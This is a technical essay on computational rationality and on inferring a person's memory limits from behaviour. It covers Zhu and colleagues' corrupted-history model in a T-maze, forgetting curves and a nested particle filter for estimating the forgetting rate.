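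Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compensated for their unreliable timing. Participants named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a button to identify a visual pattern. They earned more for responding faster but lost points if the two responses came in the wrong order. Because response times vary, the best policy leaves a gap between the responses that is long enough to make a wrong order rare but short enough not to waste time. Someone who did not foresee their own errors would have no reason to leave this gap. Predictions based on the best policy accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in average response times on the second task across four experiments.

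In another experiment, participants looked along a row of six four-letter strings and decided whether all of them were words. Their pay depended only on the final button press, but the time they spent looking at each string still depended on whether the payment scheme favoured speed or accuracy, as the model predicted. Leaving the eye's known delays out of the model made its predictions worse.

More recent work applies the approach to people's choice of reasoning strategy. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants predict how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms, with explanations of the system. Their model chooses a strategy by weighing its chance of being right against the time it takes, and it fitted the participants' decisions better than standard machine-learning models did. But the standard models didn't account for memory or reasoning time,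 so the comparison gives little evidence about whether people choose their strategies optimally.

### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The main objection to computational rationality is that it may be compatible with anything a person could do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Computational rationality predicts that a person will use the best policy they can carry out.
2. The researcher decides which policies the person can carry out.
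3. For any behaviour whatever, some such decision makes it the best available, since the researcher can always suppose that the person is capable of nothing else.
4. So no behaviour could show that computational rationality is false.

This argument against the general hypothesis is sound, and defenders of the hypothesis accept its conclusion. Lewis and colleagues say that their framework cannot be falsified and can only be more or less useful. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) explain that when a prediction fails, researchers revise their theory of the bounds, while the optimality assumption is "maintained (but not tested)". That is a reasonable way to do research, but Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from using this method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. The distinction matters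 for an assistant because, if it orders tea for a man who keeps opening the coffee room, it is relying on a claim about him.

Researchers can also choose which goals and environments to assume. In a well-known reasoning puzzle, four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and people must say which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The correct answer is A and 2. In one study, 4% of participants gave that answer, while 46% chose A and 7. Following earlier work by Oaksford and Chater, Lewis and colleagues calculated the best choice under two possible goals and two possible environments. A and 7 was the best choice in only one of the four combinations, in which people want to gain information and are used to properties that are rare. There are independent grounds for assuming rarity, since most diseases and symptoms are rare, but a sceptic may still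 suspect that the researchers chose these assumptions because they fit the common answer.

Time pressure reduces the attraction effect, and Howes and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that haste makes the simple comparisons less accurate. But in their model, more noise in the rough calculation increases reversals, so they could also have explained a larger effect under time pressure by assuming that haste makes the calculation noisier.

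One remedy is to measure the bounds separately, so that researchers can't adjust them until the model fits. In the experiment with the tone and the button, researchers estimated the speed of each participant's mental processes from data other than the results they wanted to explain. The models then accounted for a significant part of the differences between participants, though only one of the experiments had enough individual variation for this test. An assistant that only watches a person may never get such data.

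The other remedy is to fix the kind of bound in advance and see what it rules out. Suppose the model of the man at the doors leaves only his rate of forgetting unknown. Whatever that rate is, he should make no mistakes when the tea is on the right, and he should get tea on at least 70% of mornings. Frequent mistakes when the tea is on the right would therefore refute the model. (Zhu and colleagues add some randomness by applying the Boltzmann formula to values calculated from the person's own beliefs, which would make such mistakes improbable instead of impossible.) The predictions are this narrow because he has to follow the best policy given his forgetting, so a researcher can't choose a policy to match the data.

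Models of this kind sometimes predict choices incorrectly. If a third option beats $B$ but is unavailable, then by the ordering argument $B$ has only a 1/3 chance of being better than $A$, so the model predicts that people will choose $B$ less often. One experiment with gambles found this. Another, with consumer products, mostly found the opposite or no effect, and only 27 of its 262 participants consistently behaved as predicted. In a third study, the direction of the effect depended on whether people knew beforehand that the option was unavailable, a distinction the model does not make.

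I think these replies defend particular models well but leave the general hypothesis untestable. There is also too little evidence that a bound measured on one task carries over to new ones. Howes and colleagues needed a calculation noise of 0.35 to fit Wedell's gambles but 0.5 to fit the study of time pressure. They plausibly suggest that people may have been less certain of the values in the second study, but an assistant would need to know whether that was the reason before reusing either estimate.

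### Finding the best policy is itself hard

Even a well-tested model assumes that the person has found the best policy, and finding it may take far more computation than following it. To work out the best choices among three gambles, Howes and colleagues simulated between one and fifty billion cases. A billion took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, so the largest run would have taken about 17 hours. Including the computation used in the search doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then assume that the person has found the best way to search.

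Lewis and colleagues answer that the researcher has to find the policy, while the person only has to carry it out. The person's policy may have come from evolution, culture, instruction or practice. This is convincing for the experiment with the tone and the button, where participants had thousands of trials and were told their scores. It is much less convincing for someone in an unfamiliar situation, or in one that changes faster than they can learn. If the staff changed their habits every month, the man looking for tea might never settle on the best door.

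Zhu and colleagues compute the best policy for each level of memory in advance and assume that the user already follows it, apart from some noise. Their simulated users are built to do this, but a person on their first day in the building would not have had the chance to learn the policy.

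## How forgetting leads to wrong beliefs and costly actions

The man at the drinks rooms had only one notice to remember. Someone searching a house has seen and done many things and may have forgotten any of them, so a model of her memory has to cover the whole record. Zhu and colleagues build theirs in five steps:

1. The true history $h_t$ lists everything the person has observed up to time $t$ and everything she did before then.
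2. The corrupted history $\tilde h_t$ is her own record of the same events. The entry $\tilde o_t^{\,i}$ is what she remembers at time $t$ of what she saw at time $i$. It needs both labels because her memory of a single sight can change from one moment to the next.
3. The memory process $f_\theta$ turns the previous record into the current one. It adds the latest action and observation, and may then alter any entry, old or new. The cognitive bound $\theta$ sets how much it alters:

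$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1})$$

4. She forms a belief by applying Bayes' rule to the corrupted history as if it were the true one:

$$\tilde b_t(s_t) \;\propto \sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}} p(s_0)\,\Pr(\tilde o_t^{\,0}\mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t} T(s_{i-1},\tilde a_t^{\,i-1},s_i)\,\Pr(\tilde o_t^{\,i}\mid s_i)$$

5. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the values that actions have under that belief for someone with her $\theta$:

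$$P(a \mid \tilde b_t;\theta) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, Q(\tilde b_t,\,a;\,\theta)}$$

The belief formula applies the ordinary update to the whole record at once. It starts from $p(s_0)$, her belief before she saw anything, and weights each possible course of events by how well it fits every remembered action and observation. For a lost phone, which stays where it is, the formula reduces to her starting belief times the probability of each thing she remembers seeing. Apart from the randomness in step 5, all her mistakes come from the damage done in step 3.

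### Why the previous belief is not enough

Suppose the woman looking for her phone has forgotten the call in the bedroom. As before, she starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the study and 0.2 for the bedroom. She has now looked in the kitchen and the study without success. Her beliefs now depend on whether she remembers looking in the kitchen.

| Room | Belief if she remembers both looks | Belief if she has forgotten the kitchen look |
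|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Study | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Bedroom | 0.56 | 0.26 |

If she has forgotten it, she goes back to the kitchen, expecting that look to be worth 4.3 points on the same scale as before. Someone who remembered both looks would expect only 1.2 points from it, and 3.4 from a look in the bedroom. She therefore loses about 2.2 points on average by forgetting, before we count the forgotten call.

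The usual one-step update could not produce the right-hand column. It starts from her belief just before she looked in the study, when the kitchen had a probability of 0.17, and multiplies in the new observation. But that 0.17 already reflects her failed search of the kitchen, and the update cannot remove it. To find what she believes after forgetting, the model has to start again from the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and work through whatever remains on her record. Zhu and colleagues do this at every step, so the calculation gets longer as the record grows. They compare it to the way people replay and re-evaluate their memories.

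The kitchen example also shows how someone can become confidently wrong just by forgetting. Her habits favour the kitchen and she no longer remembers the evidence against it, but she has no false memory of the kitchen.

### The T-maze and the decay rule

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated T-maze, a standard test of working memory. The simulated person starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the same object marks one of the two ends at the top. To succeed, the person has to look in the room, remember the object and walk to the matching end. They can see only the three-by-three block of squares around them, and at each step they can move in one of four directions or stay put. Reaching the matching end earns $1 - 0.9\,n/N$, where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $N$ is the maximum allowed. Any other outcome earns nothing.

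Only observations of the object can be forgotten. At every step, each observation the person still remembers has a probability $\theta$ of turning into a default value. If that value is equally likely whichever object was in the room, it carries no information, and a person who remembers no other observation of the object returns to even odds. A new observation can be forgotten in the step when it arrives, so someone with $\theta = 1$ forgets the object immediately.

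A sight therefore survives $k$ steps of decay with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. With $\theta = 0.4$, a single sight survives three steps with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Now suppose the person stays for two more looks before walking off, so that by the time they have to turn, the three sights have been through 3, 4 and 5 steps of decay. The chance that at least one is left is

$$1 - (1-0.6^3)(1-0.6^4)(1-0.6^5) \approx 0.37$$

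A person with a surviving sight turns the right way, and one without guesses correctly half the time.

| $\theta$ | One look survives | At least one of three survives | Correct turn after one look | Correct turn after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 61% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 51% | 52% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

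Extra looks take time, so whether they are worthwhile depends on the limit $N$. Suppose $N$ is 30, and the journey takes 4 steps without visiting the room, 6 with one look and 8 with three. At $\theta = 0.4$, the average reward is 0.44 for guessing without a look, 0.50 for one look and 0.52 for three, so staying for three looks is best. At $\theta = 1$, one look lowers the average reward to 0.41, and guessing straight away is best.

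Zhu and colleagues did not calculate the best behaviour by hand like this. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, and trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. They describe four of the results in detail:

- With perfect memory ($\theta = 0$), the person takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right end.
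- At $\theta = 0.4$, they stay to collect more sights of the object before leaving.
- At $\theta = 0.7$, they set off, forget the object before the turn and go back down to check.
- At $\theta = 1$, they don't visit the room at all, and turn at random.

Going back makes sense at $\theta = 0.7$ because extra looks add so little, as the table shows, but only if the walk is short or the time limit is long. If the person had to remember what they saw for one step, each trip would succeed with probability 0.3 and they would need about three trips on average, compared with about 37 if they had to remember it for three steps.

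The differences between these behaviours make it possible to estimate $\theta$ by watching someone. However, Zhu and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with a single representative path and call it intuitively plausible, without comparing it with human behaviour.

### Do people look longer and look again?

Experiments in which people copy an arrangement of objects give some support to the behaviour at $\theta = 0.4$. *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* reports that participants looked at the arrangement for longer when they had to move further between it and the place where they used the information, and when they were going to rely on memory for more features. Both findings fit the idea that people put more effort into a memory that has to last.

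The behaviour at $\theta = 0.7$ is harder to interpret. In the maze, the person goes back because they have forgotten, but in copying tasks people often look back at the model although they could have remembered more. *Regulating Memory Use* notes that people take in far fewer items per look than working memory is usually estimated to hold, and that they take in more when looking takes more time or effort. *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity* studied this trade-off between looking again and remembering more in people who walked between the corners of a triangle to fetch, copy and assemble patterns of blocks.

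A person may look again because looking takes less effort than remembering. The maze model leaves out the effort of remembering, so an assistant that relied on it could mistake someone who is saving effort for someone with a poor memory. The assistant could check by observing whether the person still goes back to look when the trip is longer.

### Trusting a memory while planning for its failure

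The simulated person forms beliefs as if their corrupted history were the true one. But they act on those beliefs as if they expect to forget, because their policy was trained while they kept forgetting.

The economics paper *A Memory Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Mullainathan, 2000; published version 2002) distinguishes naive people, who apply Bayes' rule to what they recall as though it were the whole truth, from sophisticated people, who know how their memory works and correct for it. It models a naive person forecasting their income. This person has perfect records of past income but may forget events such as a compliment from the boss, and cannot tell a period whose event they have forgotten from one in which nothing happened.

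In the maze, both attitudes lead to the same belief. The chance of forgetting a sight doesn't depend on which object it showed, so forgetting one is no evidence about the object. In the phone search, the beliefs can differ. A sophisticated woman with no memory of looking in the kitchen would take into account that she had probably started there. If she thought there was more than a 75% chance that she had already looked there, the bedroom would become her best guess, and she would avoid the second trip.

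Mullainathan gives some evidence that people are naive, at least in laboratories. They judge their own memories inaccurately, and their decisions do not correct for how memorable the experimenters made each piece of information. He also describes an experiment by Thompson, Reyes and Bower in which people acting as jurors read testimony about a drunk driver. One side's testimony contained vivid but irrelevant details, such as a bowl of guacamole landing on a white carpet. These details did not affect the jurors' judgements that day, but the next day, without rereading anything, the jurors leaned towards the side that had them. Mullainathan thinks they remembered more of that side's evidence and didn't allow for why they remembered it. He accepts that people may become more sophisticated with repetition and a chance to learn.

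That concession helps justify the mixture in the maze, because practice can teach people to look for longer even if they never reason about their memory. Without practice, someone who forgets would take one look and leave, like someone with perfect memory, so an observer using the model would at first infer that they had a good memory.

Planning for one's own forgetting has difficulties of its own. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who knows he is absent-minded. The first exit from the motorway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. At an exit he can't tell which one it is or whether he has already passed one, so he has to follow the same rule at both. If $p$ is his probability of driving on, his expected payoff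 is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2$$

Always driving on gives him a payoff of 1, and always exiting gives him 0. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a paradox in how the driver reasons once he is on the road. Suppose he doesn't randomize and plans to drive past every exit. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving would be worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for keeping to his plan. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues avoid the dispute because their simulated person follows a policy fixed in advance and doesn't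 reconsider it along the way.

The driver's need to randomize can arise in the maze, however. The choice formula depends on the record only through the belief, and a person who has seen the ball once is as certain of it as one who has seen it three times. If they stand still while looking, a policy based on belief and position gives the same instructions at the first look as at the third. Without randomizing, they would either leave as soon as they were certain or stay as long as they were certain. To take about three looks on average, they would have to stay with probability 2/3 each time. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing can beat every fixed plan only for someone who, like the driver, cannot tell apart two points on the same path, so a person who could count the sights on their record would not need to randomize.

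Kaelbling and colleagues' result that a belief sums up everything useful about the past therefore does not hold here. Two people may be equally sure about the ball now, but the one who has seen it three times is less likely to become unsure soon. The learned policy uses only beliefs, so it can do no better than the best policy of that kind. Someone who also kept track of how well they had memorized the object might do better.

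### The shape of forgetting

Under the decay rule, a person is as likely to lose an old memory in the next step as a new one, so the fraction remaining after $k$ steps, $(1-\theta)^k$, falls exponentially. Most measured forgetting slows down as memories age. According to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*, most studies find that the chance of still having a memory of age $\tau$ roughly follows a power law, $\tau^{-\alpha}$, and one study reports that $\alpha$ rises from about 0.1 to 0.5 over time. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling a memory's age reduces its chance of surviving by 29%, whatever its starting age.

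If two people each lose 40% of their memories in the first step, then after ten steps the one who forgets exponentially retains 0.6%, while the one who follows the power curve $(1+k)^{-0.74}$ retains 17%. An assistant that wrongly assumed exponential forgetting could be almost certain that the woman had forgotten a call she had a fair chance of remembering.

Psychologists do not agree on which curve best describes forgetting. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, collected 916 data sets from 256 papers to see which curves fit which kinds of memory. They describe an earlier survey in which Rubin and Wenzel tried 105 curves on 210 data sets. The four that fit best were the logarithmic curve, the power curve, and two curves that depend on the square root of time. The plain exponential was not among them. Radvansky and a colleague have also found that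 well-learned material can fade in a straight line, with the same amount lost in each period, which is a growing share of what is left.

The strongest defence of the exponential rule is that averaging across people may produce a slowing curve. Suppose half of a group has $\theta = 0.1$ and the other half 0.7. On average they retain 60% after one step, 45% after two and 38% after three. The group's losses shrink from 40% to 25% to 16% per step, although nobody's own rate has changed, because the fast forgetters soon have little left to forget. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, which concerns the sense of balance, found this pattern. For individuals, the power curve's typical error was 31% larger than the exponential curve's, but the errors were almost the same when the researchers fitted one curve to everyone's data.

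This defence does not work everywhere. In *Between the lines*, participants recalled a story after different delays, and the power curve fitted better both for the group and for individuals. *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* also found that power curves fitted recognition memory best, although the curves overestimated performance after 30 minutes and underestimated it after a day.

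A compromise is to assume that one person has several memory traces of the same event, which fade at different rates. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* repeated Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1880s experiment measuring how fast he forgot lists of syllables. Across his data and three replications, a sum of two exponential curves had a smaller average error than a power curve, but the advantage largely disappeared after a penalty for the extra parameters. Zhu and colleagues could add a second rate to their memory process, but an observer would then have to estimate two rates for each person.

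### Time, distraction and repetition

Many of these curves cover hours, days or years, while a walk through a house takes seconds or minutes. Psychologists disagree about whether memories decay with time alone over such short periods. The rival explanation is interference, in which other things the person perceives or does disrupt the memory. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that psychologists who believe in decay accept that interference happens too, so the argument is about whether decay exists. *Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory* describes the debate as unresolved, with published studies on both sides.

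*The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (Norris, Hall and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that is awkward for both the view that time causes forgetting and the view that interfering items do. People had to remember a list while naming colours for 12 seconds, which should stop them from silently repeating it. One group named a colour every 750 milliseconds and another every 500. A third group also had 750 milliseconds per colour but did the harder Stroop task, in which the items interfere with naming the colour. The group with the slow, easy task forgot much less than the other two, which forgot about equally. If time alone caused the loss, all three groups should have forgotten the same amount, and if the number of interfering items alone caused it, the fast group should have forgotten more than the Stroop group.

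Interference also helps explain why people forget less over the same delay when there are long gaps between trials, a finding cited in *Short-term memory for spatial, sequential and duration information*.

So $\theta$ in the user model may not be fixed for a given person. A woman may remember the call if she walks straight from the bedroom to the kitchen, but forget it if she stacks cups and talks on the way. An estimate of $\theta$ made on a quiet evening would then be too low for a busy morning.

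Another problem is that repeated looks in the maze leave separate memories, each of which fades as fast as a single one would. At $\theta = 0.4$, if three steps of decay always follow the last look, even staring at the ball indefinitely could not raise the chance of remembering it above about 0.44. People can do better by repeating "ball" to themselves on the way. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* describes the standard account of short-term memory, in which information fades quickly unless people keep rehearsing it.

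Mullainathan includes this effect. Leaving aside reminders from similar events, his probability of recalling event $k$ at time $t$ is

$$r_{kt} = m + \rho\, R_{k,t-1}$$

Here $m$ is the baseline chance of recall, $R_{k,t-1}$ is 1 if the person recalled the event in the previous period and 0 if not, and $\rho$ is the increase in that chance from having recalled it. With $m = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.4$, someone who has just recalled an event has a 70% chance of recalling it in the next period, a 58% chance in the period after that, and a long-run chance of 50%. A forgotten event can be recalled again, with probability 0.3 in each period, whereas under the decay rule a forgotten sight never returns. Mullainathan's full version adds a term for similarity, so a new event can prompt recall of similar past ones. *Selective Memory Equilibrium (2025)* extends his analysis and finds that rehearsal links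 a person's beliefs from one period to the next, even when the events stay the same.

### Lost memories and false ones

In the maze, a person who forgets every sighting of the ball knows that they don't know where to go, so they can decide to go back and check. A person with a false memory would be certain of the wrong direction and would have no reason to go back. Suppose that with $\theta = 0.4$ a single sighting has to last three steps, and that half of the lost sightings turn into a sighting of the other object. Without checking again, the person would turn the wrong way 39% of the time, as often as someone who guesses after forgetting.

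People also distort and invent memories. *Recall of advertisements after various lapses of time* notes that participants in memory experiments who fail to recall something tend to give another answer instead of none. Researchers still disagree about whether the original memory is gone or another item has overtaken it. Mullainathan mentions Frederic Bartlett's finding that people retelling a story often edit out the parts that don't fit, but he leaves both distorted and invented memories out of his model.

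The general memory process in Zhu and colleagues can replace an entry with anything, so it allows for both lost and false memories, but they test only lost memories in their maze. They acknowledge that this decay rule is probably too simple to describe people realistically, and say other researchers can replace the memory process with their own. A version with false memories would have to specify which errors people make and how often. The woman may misremember leaving her phone in the kitchen because she usually leaves it there, or in the study because she left it there yesterday, and the two errors would send her to different rooms.

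## Estimating a person's memory limit while watching them act

In the maze, the assistant sees everything the person sees and every move they make. It doesn't know how fast they forget, $\theta$, or which sights of the object they still remember, and it can't work out one without the other. What they remember depends on how fast they forget, while the only evidence of how fast they forget is behaviour that depends on what they remember. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the assistant estimate both together, with an update after each move:

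$$p(\tilde h_{t-1},\theta \mid h_t)\;\propto\; P(a_{t-1}\mid \tilde b_{t-1};\theta)\sum_{\tilde h_{t-2}} f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}\mid \tilde h_{t-2},o_{t-1},a_{t-2})\;p(\tilde h_{t-2},\theta\mid h_{t-1})$$

The last factor in the formula is what the assistant believed before the latest move. The memory process $f_\theta$ gives the probability that forgetting turned the person's earlier record into the later one, and the sum covers every earlier record that could have become the later one. The factor in front of the sum is the probability of the person's move, given the belief that the later record supports. A combination of $\theta$ and a record therefore gains weight if it made the move likely. The record is one step behind the history because a move shows what the person remembered when they chose it.

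Summing the result over all possible records gives the probability of each $\theta$. Summing it over $\theta$ gives the probability of each record, and so of each belief the person might currently hold.

### Why the exact answer takes too long

The sum is hard to compute because the number of possible memory records grows exponentially. If the person has seen the ball 10 times, they may or may not remember each sighting, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible records. With 30 sightings there are more than a billion. The number grows even faster if memory can replace any entry with any possible observation. With only five possible observations, there are almost 10 million possible records of 10 steps.

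According to Zhu and colleagues, the exact calculation takes $O(|S|^t\, t!)$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $t$ the number of steps so far. Their approximate method takes $O(N_\theta N_{\tilde h}\, t\,|S|)$, where $N_\theta$ is the number of candidate values of $\theta$ and $N_{\tilde h}$ the number of guessed records per candidate. These expressions show how the computation grows and leave out constant factors. With 20 states, 10 steps, 11 candidates and 100 guessed records per candidate, the first comes to about $4 \times 10^{19}$ and the second to 220,000. Ten more steps double the second figure and multiply the first by more than $10^{24}$.

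The maze is easier to handle than these figures suggest. Every sighting of the ball shows the same thing and is equally likely to fade from memory, so the assistant only needs to track how many the person still remembers. With thirty sightings, it has to consider 31 cases instead of a billion. The approximation is needed for richer memories, where it matters which entry was lost or what replaced it.

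### The nested particle filter, line by line

A particle filter replaces a huge set of possibilities with a manageable number of weighted guesses, called particles. The searchers for the Air France wreck represented its possible positions similarly. *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models* (Crisan and Míguez, 2013) introduced a two-layer version for systems with a fixed unknown parameter and a changing hidden state. In the maze, the outer guesses are values of $\theta$. Each outer guess $\theta^i$ has its own set of inner guesses $\tilde h^{(i,j)}$, which are records that someone with that $\theta$ might now have.

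After each move, the algorithm in Zhu and colleagues does the following:

1. It simulates forgetting. For every inner guess, it adds the latest action and observation to the record and lets the memory process delete entries at random, at the rate $\theta^i$.
2. It computes the belief $\tilde b^{(i,j)}$ that a person with that record would hold, working through the whole record again.
3. It scores the observed move. The score $L^{(i,j)}$ is the probability that someone with that belief and that $\theta$ would have made it.
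4. It reweights the inner guesses, multiplying each weight by its score: $w^{(i,j)} \leftarrow w^{(i,j)} L^{(i,j)}$.
5. It reweights the outer guesses. Each $\theta^i$ has its weight multiplied by the total of its inner weights, $w^i \leftarrow w^i \sum_j w^{(i,j)}$, and the algorithm then rescales the outer weights to add up to 1.
6. It rescales the inner weights so that they add up to 1 within each $\theta^i$.

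The inner weights under each $\theta^i$ added up to 1 before the move, so their total in step 5 is the average score of that $\theta^i$'s guesses. This total is high if the people $\theta^i$ describes would mostly have done what this person did. Step 6 has to come last because it makes the inner weights add up to 1 under every $\theta^i$, after which their totals can't be used to compare values of $\theta$.

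### One update with invented numbers

Suppose the assistant considers only two values, $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.7$, and gives each a probability of one half. The person has seen the ball once, their memory of it has decayed for two steps, and they now either go back to look again or walk on. A person who has forgotten the ball goes back with probability 0.9, and one who remembers it goes back with probability 0.02. Both of these probabilities are made up for this example.

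Under $\theta = 0$, every inner guess still contains the ball, so the probability of going back is 0.02. Under $\theta = 0.7$, the sight survives with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so about 9 in every 100 inner guesses still contain it. The average score for going back is then

$$0.91 \times 0.9 + 0.09 \times 0.02 \approx 0.821$$

| What the person does | Probability if $\theta = 0$ | Probability if $\theta = 0.7$ | New probability of $\theta = 0.7$ |
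|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to look | 0.02 | 0.821 | 0.98 |
| Walks straight on | 0.98 | 0.179 | 0.15 |

Going back is much stronger evidence than walking on. It multiplies the odds of a poor memory by 41, while walking on divides them by only about 5.5, because even a forgetful person sometimes remembers or guesses. If the person goes back on one trip and walks straight on during the next, the probability of $\theta = 0.7$ falls only from 0.98 to 0.88.

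The inner weights change too. Before the move, the assistant thinks there is a 46% chance that the person has forgotten the ball. This rises to 97% if they go back and falls to 8% if they walk on. An assistant deciding whether to remind the person would use this figure as well as $\theta$, since even someone with a poor memory may remember the ball this time.

The calculation assumes enough inner guesses to get the proportions right. With only ten guesses for $\theta = 0.7$, there is a 39% chance that none of them still contains the ball. Walking on would then score 0.10 instead of 0.18, and the probability of $\theta = 0.7$ would drop to 0.09. Until the person looked again, all ten guesses would describe someone who had forgotten the ball, because lost sights never return under the decay rule.

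### Keeping the same candidates throughout

Crisan and Míguez note that an ordinary particle filter doesn't converge on the right answer in general if, instead of using two layers, it treats $\theta$ as a part of the hidden state that never changes. Particle filters usually resample, discarding guesses with tiny weights and copying those with large ones. Because $\theta$ never changes, copies of a value stay identical, and after a while only a few of the original values are left.

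Crisan and Míguez's filter changes each $\theta$ slightly at every step, which they call jittering, so that it can reach values it did not start with. An earlier method, SMC², also tries new values but reruns the whole history for each one, so its total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Crisan and Míguez avoid the rerun by assuming that a small change in $\theta$ makes only a small difference to the estimate of the hidden state. They prove that the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{M}$, where $N$ is the number of outer guesses and $M$ is the number of inner guesses for each, so halving the error takes four times as many of both. In a simulation of a chaotic system lasting about 40,000 steps, far too long for SMC², their filter estimated the parameters accurately.

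The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues print uses neither jittering nor resampling. It keeps the same values of $\theta$ throughout and changes only their weights. The computation per step also grows, because the algorithm recomputes beliefs from an ever-longer record. In the assistant they build later, however, the memory guesses restart on each trip, and only the weights on $\theta$ carry over.

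In these respects it is closer to an older scheme that Crisan and Míguez attribute to Papavasiliou, which fixes a random set of parameter values in advance and runs a particle filter for each. They say that scheme may need a very large number of values, since most of them can turn out to be far from the truth. This hardly matters for a single number between 0 and 1, where 11 evenly spaced values cover the range reasonably well. Zhu and colleagues also have a good reason not to try new values, since each one needs its own trained policy and training is slow. The number of policies would become a problem with more limits, since a user model with four limits, each taking 11 values, would need 14,641 policies.

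### How well the method recovers θ

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with known values of $\theta$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They watched each person for 100 steps, enough for several trips through the maze, and repeated this with 5 random seeds, for 55 runs in all. The assistant began by assigning equal probability to each of the same 11 values. Its estimate was the posterior mean, the average of the candidate values weighted by their probabilities.

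The average error after 100 steps was 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. It would be 0.27 for someone who always answered 0.5 without watching. The error had fallen 90% from its level after the first step by step 45, and 95% by step 78. Most of the improvement came within 20 to 30 steps, or two or three trips.

If the standard error was calculated over all 55 runs, the errors of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.026, three times their average. Errors can't be negative, so most of the final estimates must have been almost exactly right and a few noticeably wrong. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how much the assistant should trust its estimate for one particular person.

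The first move was often very informative. For example, someone with no memory has no reason to visit the room, so a first step towards it is evidence against $\theta = 1$. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may depend on the task's design. A first step through a house would usually reveal much less.

In one run, the person's true $\theta$ was 0.4. For some time the assistant could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, and it settled on 0.4 only after seeing more moves. The posterior mean is a poor guide during this period. If the assistant thinks 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the mean is 0.5, a value for which it has little evidence. It would do better to consider both values when choosing how to help.

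The test measured only how accurately the method estimated $\theta$. Zhu and colleagues do not report how accurately it tracked what the simulated people remembered or believed from moment to moment, although a reminder's usefulness depends on that.

### What noisier choices do

Random moves weaken the evidence. Suppose that, in the invented example, they raised the probability of going back from 0.02 to 0.2 for the person with perfect memory and lowered it from 0.82 to 0.6 for the forgetful one. Going back would then raise the probability of $\theta = 0.7$ to only 0.75.

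Zhu and colleagues varied the noise in their simulations, but they describe $\tau$, the setting that controls it, in two incompatible ways. In their choice formula, $\tau$ multiplies the values of the actions, and they call it an inverse temperature, so a larger $\tau$ should make choices less random, as a larger $\beta$ does. But in their appendix, they say that a high $\tau$ makes actions more random.

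The simulation results agree with the appendix. The simulations used fixed $\tau$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, along with one that fell gradually from 5 to 1 to imitate a person growing more confident. The error became small in every case except $\tau = 10$, where it fell more slowly and stayed higher. The simulations therefore probably divided by $\tau$ instead of multiplying.

The main results use $\tau = 3$, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a competent person with a reasonable amount of randomness. This is hard to translate into a value of $\beta$. Rewards in the maze never exceed 1, so dividing the values of the actions by 3 would make the best action at most 1.4 times as likely as the worst, which is too random for a competent person. Instead, $\tau$ probably rescales the trained policy's internal scores, which need not be in units of reward. So the experiment shows that the method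 tolerates some noise, but not how noisy a real person could be before it stops working.

### What the result depends on

The assistant in the experiment knew a great deal that an assistant in a house would have to find out or guess.

- It knew the person's goal. With the invented numbers, a single trip back to the room for a dropped glove would multiply the odds of a poor memory by 41.
- It knew how the maze works, and so did the person. If someone has the two ends mixed up, they will turn the wrong way with a perfect memory. The assistant would conclude that they had forgotten the ball and remind them of it, and they would turn the wrong way again.
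- It received the same observations as the person. In a house, the assistant may think the woman saw her phone on the bed when she was looking out of the window. She can't remember what she never noticed, but the assistant would count this as forgetting.
- It knew the form that forgetting takes. If a person's memories faded along the power curve $(1+k)^{-0.74}$ instead, an assistant using the decay rule would put $\theta$ at 0.4 when they had to remember the ball for one step, but at 0.16 when they had to remember it for ten. The estimate would depend on how long the trips were, and would be wrong for trips of any other length.
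- It could rely on $\theta$ staying the same. The method gives old evidence as much weight as new. If the person in the invented example walked straight on during ten trips and then became tired enough to have $\theta = 0.7$, they would have to go back five times in a row before the assistant thought $\theta = 0.7$ more likely than $\theta = 0$.
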